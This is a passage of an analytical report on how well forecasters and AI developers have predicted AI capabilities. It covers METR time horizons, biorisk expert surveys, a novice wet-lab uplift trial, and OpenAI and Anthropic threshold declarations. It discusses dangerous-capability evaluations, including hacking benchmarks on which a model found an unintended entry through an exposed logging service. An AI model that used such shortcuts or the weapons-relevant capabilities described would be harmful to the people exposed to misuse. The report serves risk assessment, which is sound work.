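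Scatter in real data makes the change harder to see. If individual models vary around the trend by half a doubling, a factor of 1.4, the faster pace takes three and a half months to push a model outside that range. Developers release only a few leading models in that time. A backtest wouldn't have helped the forecaster either, because it can only show that the method works at paces already in the data.

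The forecaster could instead fit only the past year of results. This would reveal a change in the trend sooner, but some apparent changes would be only noise, and a few unusually good models could move the predicted date by years. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much room there is to detect a real change late or mistake noise for one. A safety team can keep the dates from both fits and prepare for the earlier one.

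### What the public record can support

Costa tried to forecast capability milestones from public data and concluded that the data couldn't support a forecast without strong extra assumptions. The resulting audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, 27 of them closed and 35 with publicly available weights.

Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. The open systems all have compute estimates but no time horizons, and 19 of the 27 closed systems have no compute estimate. Any relation between compute and time horizon must therefore be fitted to those seven systems. None of them is a closed model released in 2026, so the fitted relation stops before most of the acceleration that METR reported. Forecasters can use release dates instead, as Pimpale and colleagues did, but they can't use a date-based trend to predict what would happen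 if a law or an agreement limited compute.

The sources are just as narrow, with 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results (73%) coming from METR's time-horizon programme. Averaging 52 measurements with independent errors would shrink the error about sevenfold, but it would not shrink errors that all 52 share, such as consistent overestimates of how long tasks take people. A forecaster who treats the results as independent will therefore draw an interval that is too narrow. Costa says this is not a criticism of METR, whose openness about its methods made the audit possible. The evidence lacks measurements of the same models by a second group using its own methods.

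The test also changed in January 2026, when METR replaced version 1.0 of its task set with version 1.1, which has more long tasks. Costa compared the seven systems that METR had measured on both versions and estimated that one doubling on the old test corresponded to 1.206 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. On that estimate, a seven-month doubling time on the old test becomes 5.8 months on the new one without any model improving faster, and the 21-month wait in the earlier example becomes about 17. Someone who combined old scores for early models with new scores for later ones could therefore mistake an effect of the new test for faster progress.

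Costa's audit has limits. The 62 systems are a selection, seven is a small number for estimating a scale, and the calculation treats the old scores as exact. The audit also covers only public data. Developers know their own compute and can run old models on new tests, so they should be able to forecast better than outsiders. Costa asks outsiders to state the test version, tools and token budget behind each forecast, and to set their backtest rules in advance.

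METR changed the test again in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the update, which adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The human times for the longer tasks are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a test problem, so the scale is least certain in the range where the newest models fall. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in scale between the two versions would take about 31 models measured on both.

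## How accurate have experts and practised forecasters been?

Many of the outcomes people fear from AI, such as an epidemic it helped to cause, have no past measurements from which to draw a trend line. Researchers who want a numerical estimate for these outcomes have to ask people for their judgement, usually specialists in the subject and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics.

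### Epidemic risk and a virology test

The largest study of expert views on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 scenarios, each supposing that AI had reached a particular level of ability by early 2026.

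The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Several other scenarios raised the estimate by about as much, and the generalists gave similar answers.

Most participants expected AI to match a top team only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, more than five years early. The median expert had linked this result to a fivefold rise in risk. The institute thinks AI had probably also met a second condition, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

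It is unclear how to interpret the 1.5% after that. At face value, the experts' forecast for 2028 has risen from 0.3% to 1.5%. But an expert who expected AI to match virologists in the 2030s was probably imagining a much more capable model than o3, and may have been thinking of that model's other abilities. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, distinguishes conditional questions like this one from causal ones, which ask what a change would bring about by itself. If AI matches virologists by early 2026, it has also improved quickly in general, so part of the rise to 1.5% may come from its other abilities.

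An oddity in the experts' answers was visible before anyone tested o3. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, slightly less than if AI had scored well on a troubleshooting test. The two medians are practically equal, but making a live virus brings someone much closer to causing an epidemic than answering questions does. The experts seem to have treated the score as a sign that AI could already give practical help. Their 1.25% estimate fell back to 0.4% when they assumed that developers protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safeguards) and that the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

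### Novices in a laboratory

An experiment can test whether AI gives that practical help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI blocked.

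Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks modelled the route from a genetic sequence to a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed all three.

A gap of one person is no evidence that AI hindered anyone, and other results suggest that it helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval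 from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial was too small to detect a modest effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many. The trial was large enough to detect a big effect. If AI had raised the success rate fivefold, about 25 of the 77 would have finished, but four did.

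The result applies to mid-2025 models and to people with four hours of training in using them. It does not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

### What forecasters expected from the trial

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks. The last two columns are calculated from the medians.

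| Group | Internet only | With AI | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.25 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.33 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest on both success rates, and their 8% for the internet group was about right. Their 16% for the AI group was too high by more than chance can explain. If the true rate were 16%, four or fewer successes in 77 would happen less than 1% of the time.

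Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate for both success rates, perhaps because people who do this work every day misjudge how hard it is for a beginner. But thresholds concern uplift, and the virologists' forecasts look better on that measure. Their median forecasts imply that AI would make success 1.33 times as likely, close to the trial's pooled estimate of 1.4, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The comparison is rough because the ratio of two medians can differ from the ratio a typical virologist had in mind. Still, it shows that the ranking of the groups depends on whether an assessor grades success rates or uplift.

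The ranking is also uncertain because the groups were small. None of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant by the usual standard. When they resampled the forecasts, superforecasters came first, biosecurity experts second and virologists last in a little over three-quarters of the samples. All of this evidence concerns a single trial.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results. They estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

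That is a small change after such a surprising result, but the forecasters had never expected success in the trial to raise the risk of an outbreak much. If a future trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. Even if half the participants succeeded, it would be only 1.3%.

The forecasters also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one participant in 77. Four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%, so the forecasters agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Their earlier guesses were much too high, and they may now be relying too heavily on one result.

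### The record on test scores

The two biology studies suggest that forecasters expect AI's test scores to rise more slowly than they do, and expect AI to provide practical help sooner than it does. There is much more evidence on test scores.

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. They worked in teams and won prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Hadshar writes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

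The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, four of them about AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
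| Score reached on MMLU (broad knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. But they largely reflect the same development, that language models improved faster than expected. Treated as a single event, they favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

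Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen, which suits simple rules.

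AI researchers have also predicted some milestones too late. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded two surveys in which Katja Grace asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 did well. Of the milestones that could be graded in 2023, they had predicted six too early and six too late. In the summer of 2022, Grace put the same questions to a mostly new group. Nine milestones came earlier than that group's median forecast and none came later. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. ChatGPT met five more within about three months, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

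Alexander suspects that many of the researchers gave a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of calculating a date. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the typical predicted date moved back by three years. The wording of the question had a larger effect. In 2016, the median prediction for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When Grace asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2138. An assessor could have seen from this, before any outcome was known, that few of the researchers had a settled view.

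*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, describes contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

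### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median expert forecast of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, a year after the paper, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The 60% forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but that score ignores how early the proof came. If the 60% were spread evenly over the 15 years to 2040, the first year would get only about 4%.

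The panel's forecasts for time horizons fell behind even sooner. In the survey wave described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), members predicted METR's horizon at an 80% success rate for the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by December, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. In 18 days, the horizon had grown by about nine-tenths of what the median expert expected over eight months, measured in doublings.

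The same experts gave 2030 as the median date for an eight-hour horizon, and the superforecasters gave 2028. A horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes would reach eight hours in early 2027 even if it doubled at the older rate of once every seven months.

In this wave the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, the reverse of 2022. They had also made larger upward revisions to their ratings of AI's likely effect on society by 2040. Panel members give these ratings on a ten-level scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months the average superforecaster rating rose by 0.39 and the average expert rating by 0.20. People with sound forecasts shouldn't be able to guess which way their next revision will go, because they would already have made it. One upward revision proves little, but if the ratings keep rising wave after wave, the early ones were too low, and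 an assessor will know that long before 2040.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

### Why the errors run in opposite directions

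The record is clear for test scores, because separate groups made the same mistake over several years. The evidence on forecasts of how much practical help AI gives people comes from one trial and 77 forecasters. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science, so their overestimate in this trial may have more to do with how people forecast trials than with AI.

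The tournament's forecasts about green technology are a loose parallel, and they were too optimistic. Participants expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. In those cases too, progress depended on getting something to work physically and at scale.

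The trial's records suggest why a model can score well on a test but be of little use to a beginner. Specialists write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. In the DNA task, the AI group placed its first orders sooner but got the right materials no more often, because models often proposed incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Participants who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

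Some of these obstacles may shrink quickly, because novices are getting more practice with AI and newer models make fewer mistakes with sequences. Forecasters who assume that hands-on help will always lag could therefore underestimate AI again, as they did with test scores.

For now, how to correct an expert's forecast depends on what the threshold measures. Experts' dates are probably too late for thresholds based on Virology Capabilities Test scores or the length of a software task, but their estimates of beginners' success in a laboratory may well be too high. When a threshold refers loosely to "helping" novices, it is unclear which correction to make. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* gives a median date of late 2025 for AI that can support novices in acquiring and deploying biological weapons. Someone who counts good answers to a novice's questions as support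 would say the forecast came true, while someone who wants to see novices succeed could cite the trial and say that nobody has shown this.

### Predicting uplift from test scores

Trials like this one take months, and developers release new models faster than that. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to fill the gap with a statistical model. They measure uplift as a ratio,

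U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without it)

and suggest fitting a regression to past trials:

U ≈ β1·BM1 + β2·BM2 + … + βn·BMn

Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the change in predicted uplift for each additional point on that benchmark. A developer could then put a new model's scores into the formula and get a predicted uplift within a day. The developer would run a human trial only as a spot check, or when the prediction passed a preset level.

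If it worked, a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores would supply the link that the biology experts had to guess at, between a virology score and practical help. Nobody has tested it yet, and there is very little data to fit it to. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful uplift, and only five have a figure for U. Counting each model separately, those five give nine figures, between 0.94 and 2.5. With five benchmarks in the formula, a researcher would have to estimate five slopes from nine numbers. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together from one model to the next, so it would be hard to tell which benchmark mattered.

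The figures are also noisy. In the system card (safety report) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons. In a later trial of the same kind of task, it reported 1.5 for the same model. A regression predicts one number for a given set of benchmark scores, so it would have missed at least one of these results by a wide margin.

Nearly all the past studies also had people write plans or answer questions, and only laboratory work shows whether a plan succeeds. Anthropic's studies found uplift ratios of 1.8 and 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. A formula fitted to those ratios would have predicted an uplift of about 2 in the laboratory trial, where participants had Opus 4 and several comparable models. The trial found 0.79 on its main measure and about 1.4 with the tasks pooled, although the pooled interval includes 2.

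Vaccaro and colleagues recognise that safe tasks may be poor stand-ins for dangerous ones. They suggest accepting a stand-in only if it predicts results on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25, meaning it accounts for more than a quarter of the variation. That is a low bar, since the typical error at an R² of 0.25 is only about 13% smaller than the error from guessing the average every time.

The plan to hold trials only when the formula predicts high uplift would also miss cases where the formula's prediction is too low, because nobody would run a trial to check it. Random spot checks would catch some of these errors if the trials were large enough to detect a worrying amount of uplift.

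### Probabilities without a track record

Even with a perfect measure of uplift, forecasters would still have to estimate how much that uplift raises the chance of an epidemic. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, and much of their argument also applies to epidemics. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of millions of similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither comparable past cases nor a tested theory, so their probabilities are only personal judgements.

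Scoring the forecasts afterwards doesn't help much, because the probabilities are so small. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an epidemic at 0.3% a year, another puts it at 1.5%, and a year passes without one. That result was 99.7% likely if the first expert was right and 98.5% likely if the second was, so it favours the first by about 1.01 to 1. It would take around 190 years without an epidemic for the evidence to reach 10 to 1.

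The tournament gives little support for judging long-term forecasts by a forecaster's record on quicker questions. Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so choosing the most accurate people would not have told a policymaker whether to worry more or less. Hadshar also found inconsistent answers in a survey after the tournament. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but a 3% chance that it would happen before 2100, which is impossible because the second period contains the first. AI experts made the same mistake by a wider margin, with 15% and 5%.

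One answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is to build the estimate from parts that people can check. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, starts from a test result in which AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. It then uses historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events to estimate the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. The final figure is still uncertain, but critics can point to the input they think is wrong, and a laboratory trial can improve at least one of the inputs.

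Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, has defended the biology study on different grounds. According to a news report carried by WISH Pittsburgh, forecasts of very rare events are unreliable and the participants misjudged the pace of AI, but Rosenberg argues that the results as a whole still suggest that near-term AI could meaningfully increase the risk. This claim is more modest than the 1.5% estimate, and the agreement between the experts and the generalists gives it some support. But both groups made the same error about o3, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

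Policymakers also have to make decisions even when they lack a sound probability. In the scenario where AI has enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the experts thought safeguards and DNA screening would cut the yearly risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. If the epidemic killed 100,000 people, the smallest toll the question allowed, these measures would save an average of 850 lives a year, or 85 if the experts' figures are ten times too high. If the measures are worth their cost at both figures, the weak basis of the probability doesn't matter for that decision. If they are worth it only at the higher figure, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies in full.

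AI systems may soon make forecasts like these much easier to collect and compare. According to Astral Codex Ten, these systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But most warnings about capability thresholds are conditional, and the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is preparing a new benchmark to measure how much that has changed.

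## What happened after developers predicted their own models' capabilities?

AI developers test their models months before outsiders can, so their predictions should be better informed than anyone else's. Since early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have made several predictions about whether their models would soon cross the companies' own capability thresholds, and they have since announced a conclusion in each case.

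### Five predictions and their verdicts

| Developer and subject | Prediction | Evidence given with it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological and similar weapons | February 2025: near-future models may well need stronger protections | The pace of progress | May 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with the protections, without deciding whether it needs them |
| OpenAI, biology | 18 June 2025: upcoming models will reach High | No test scores | 17 July 2025: OpenAI "treats" ChatGPT agent as High |
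| OpenAI, cybersecurity | 10 December 2025: each new model could reach High | Score on hacking exercises up from 27% to 76% in three months | 5 February 2026: OpenAI "treats" GPT-5.3-Codex as High |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | 7 August 2026: Astra might be at Critical | Internal tests and expert assessments | 1 September 2026: OpenAI judges that Astra meets Critical |
| Anthropic, AI research | Autumn 2026: the company "may imminently meet" its threshold | Its rate of progress | 10 November 2026: Anthropic declares the threshold met, based on expected progress |

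In every case, the company that made the prediction also judged the outcome. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group advises the leadership, which makes the decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

All the verdicts came within about three months of the predictions, and OpenAI's came after 29, 57 and 25 days. Preparing a model for release usually takes longer than that, so some of these predictions were probably about systems that already existed, and the one about Astra certainly was. This makes the predictions more reliable, but weak evidence that developers can predict a year ahead when a model will reach a threshold.

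### ChatGPT agent and biology

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the advisory group had found the model below High in every category. Two months later, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High, without giving a date or probability. It conceded that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, but considered it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

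ChatGPT agent, which came out the following month, belonged to the same family as o3 and added a web browser and a tool for running code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed results. The model did no better than its predecessors on virology troubleshooting questions, where even the much older GPT-4o beat the average human score. It was OpenAI's best model so far on questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, but it scored below the 42% median of 19 scientists with PhDs. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, it beat the 80th-percentile score of PhD experts (63%) but not the experts' consensus score (80%).

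Outside testers found a clearer improvement on questions that depend on thorough searches of the literature. SecureBio chose ten very hard biology questions of this kind, and ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3. It failed SecureBio's 15 hard virology questions, as o3 had. Seven biosecurity experts then spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it would mostly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience, whereas OpenAI's threshold concerns novices. It still made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

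OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. It applied the safeguards anyway because earlier models had already been on the cusp, and several small improvements could together push a model past the threshold. This precaution is sensible, because a company that only compares each model with the previous one could cross any threshold without noticing. But this reasoning also means that no particular test result marked the crossing, so nobody can check whether it happened in July 2025, earlier or later.

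OpenAI's wording did not become firmer with newer models. It made the same admission about GPT-5's reasoning model soon afterwards, and in February 2026 it still said it was "treating" its newest coding model as High in biology. That model also scored below the scientists' 42% on the protocol questions, although OpenAI ran the test without a browser.

The best outside evidence is the laboratory trial of summer 2025, which found no clear benefit for novices but compared AI with today's internet rather than with OpenAI's 2021 baseline. So although the forecast that OpenAI would apply its High safeguards to a model that year came true within a month, there is still no agreement on whether the forecast that a model would give novices meaningful help in making a weapon has come true.

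### Two months from warning to safeguards

The cybersecurity prediction had better evidence behind it. In November 2025 OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below High but expected models to reach it "in the near future". OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published on 10 December, gave the scores behind that expectation. GPT-5 had scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November on capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI expected this trend to continue and said it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

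Axios noted in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* that OpenAI did not say which models it meant or exactly when it expected them. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main cause for concern was the models' ability to work for long periods, and said a defended network would catch such brute-force attacks "pretty easily".

The next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, came out later in December. OpenAI judged it below High and repeated the prediction. GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February and was the first model OpenAI treated as High. It solved no more of the professional-level capture-the-flag challenges than GPT-5.2-Codex, although OpenAI had used rising scores on those challenges to support its warning.

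OpenAI used other tests to decide the matter. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three "canary thresholds", one for each skill that OpenAI had found in past attacks that did severe harm. The skills are finding exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. Its biggest gain was in 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, where a model passes a scenario if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed nine scenarios, GPT-5.2-Codex eight and GPT-5.3-Codex twelve. In two scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex also found an unintended way in through a logging service that exposed secrets. After OpenAI closed the gap, the model solved one as designed and failed the other.

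OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which it measures with CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 challenges and three runs at each, the difference is about three runs in 102, which chance could easily produce. OpenAI could have made the same announcement in December if a few runs had gone differently.

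Irregular, the outside tester, found a smaller improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 86% of its network-attack challenges, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 100% for GPT-5.2's general reasoning model. It scored 72% on finding and exploiting flaws, slightly below both older models, and solved none of the challenges in a separate test of long, multi-stage attacks. The comparison is rough because the older models ran in different software, but these figures alone would not have led anyone to announce a new risk level.

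A forecasting question based on the December warning would also have been hard to resolve because OpenAI's description of a High model changed. In December, OpenAI described a High model as one that could develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions. In February, it described one that automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The February description requires more automation but allows less well-defended targets, so a model could meet one description and not the other.

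### Astra and the Critical level

The Astra case went further. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the definition.

In between, the company had gathered stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. With these results and the two exploit chains that Astra built for the expert testers, OpenAI had demonstrated most of what it claimed.

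In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, OpenAI called the model its first "to reach" the Critical level. Its system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex had made no such claim about those models.

### Anthropic's two declarations

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it decided that the model did not require AI Safety Level 3, its stronger set of protections against weapons misuse and model theft. But it acknowledged a "very real possibility" that near-future models would. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then started building the protections it later used for Claude Opus 4, because it thought upcoming models were increasingly likely to meet the threshold.

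Anthropic released Opus 4 under those protections in May. The policy required them if a model reached the threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic said that it did not know whether Opus 4 needed the protections and that it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. By removing them, Anthropic would in effect have publicly admitted a false alarm.

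A commenter on the critical post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that had reached the level differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. The safeguards are the same in practice, but treating a model as if it had reached the level provides no outcome to check a prediction against. Anthropic's own trials found that Opus 4 helped people a good deal with planning, while the laboratory trial found no clear benefit in physical work. Whether the February prediction came true depends on which of these results someone counts.

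The declaration on AI research in November 2026 had a similar run-up. Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the next version, as Zinner recounts, it said that it had. The declaration came five days after METR, an outside evaluator, estimated that the pace of the company's progress had roughly doubled. The declaration was itself a prediction, since Anthropic based it on what it expected from future models. This prediction is easier to check than the others because outsiders can see over the next year whether Anthropic's scores keep rising at double the old rate, though it will be harder to show that AI is the reason.

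### What "treated as High" tells an assessor

"Treated as High" and "cannot rule out" describe decisions, and a decision to apply safeguards can be right even if the capability is probably absent. Suppose C is the cost of the safeguards, L is the harm they would prevent if the model has the capability, and q is the probability that it does. A company should apply them when

q × L > C, or q > C / L

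If the harm would be 50 times the cost of the safeguards, they are worthwhile whenever a model has more than a 2% chance of having the dangerous capability. A company that followed this rule for twenty models, each with a 5% chance, would be right to add the safeguards every time, but on average only one of the models would have the capability. Counting all twenty announcements as confirmed predictions would be wrong, on average, for nineteen of them.

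The canary tests have the same limitation. OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary for High but not sufficient. Suppose an assessor gives a model a 20% chance of being at High before the tests, and every model at High passes. If half of the models below High would also pass, a pass raises the chance to 33%. If only a tenth would, a pass raises it to 71%. To measure this false-alarm rate, OpenAI would need an independent way of knowing which models are below High. In the small training runs described earlier, the experimenter could build models that were certain to lack the skill, but nobody has done that for hacking.

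Failing a canary test is more informative than passing one. If a model must be able to pass every test to be High, and the testers got it to show its full ability, one failure is enough to put it below High. Developers therefore often make a stronger claim when they say a model is below a threshold than when they say it might be above.

Public accounts tend to leave out this qualification. On the day GPT-5.3-Codex came out, OpenAI wrote in the system card that it lacked definitive evidence that the model reached High. The same day, Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that it was the company's first model that "hits" High (Fortune, 2026). Axios wrote that ChatGPT agent "did indeed rate" High. A forecasting site that resolved questions from headlines would have marked both predictions as correct.

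Another problem is that the developer controls the whole process. It writes the threshold, chooses and runs the tests, announces the result, and decides when to stop testing or change the tests. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI replaced its capture-the-flag set with a harder one on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower. The change was reasonable because some of the old challenges had become trivial, and OpenAI reran its earlier models on the new set for comparison. But outsiders following a trend across several system cards have to notice each such change. These problems can arise even when a developer acts in good faith. A safety team that has publicly warned that a threshold is near will find it awkward to announce two months later that the next model is nowhere close.

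### The case for acting early

Fortune (2025) quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who couldn't say for sure that ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. His position follows from the rule above. A developer can't take back what people have learned from a public model, while too much caution mostly costs money and annoys some users.

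Acting on a prediction also gives developers time to build protections. Anthropic said that starting early let it develop and refine its protections before it needed them. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, told Axios that detecting biological misuse would require "near perfection", and that even one failure in 100,000 would be too many (Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025)). Developers can't build a system that reliable in the week after a positive test. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, presented the High classification without definitive evidence as a practice for other developers to follow.

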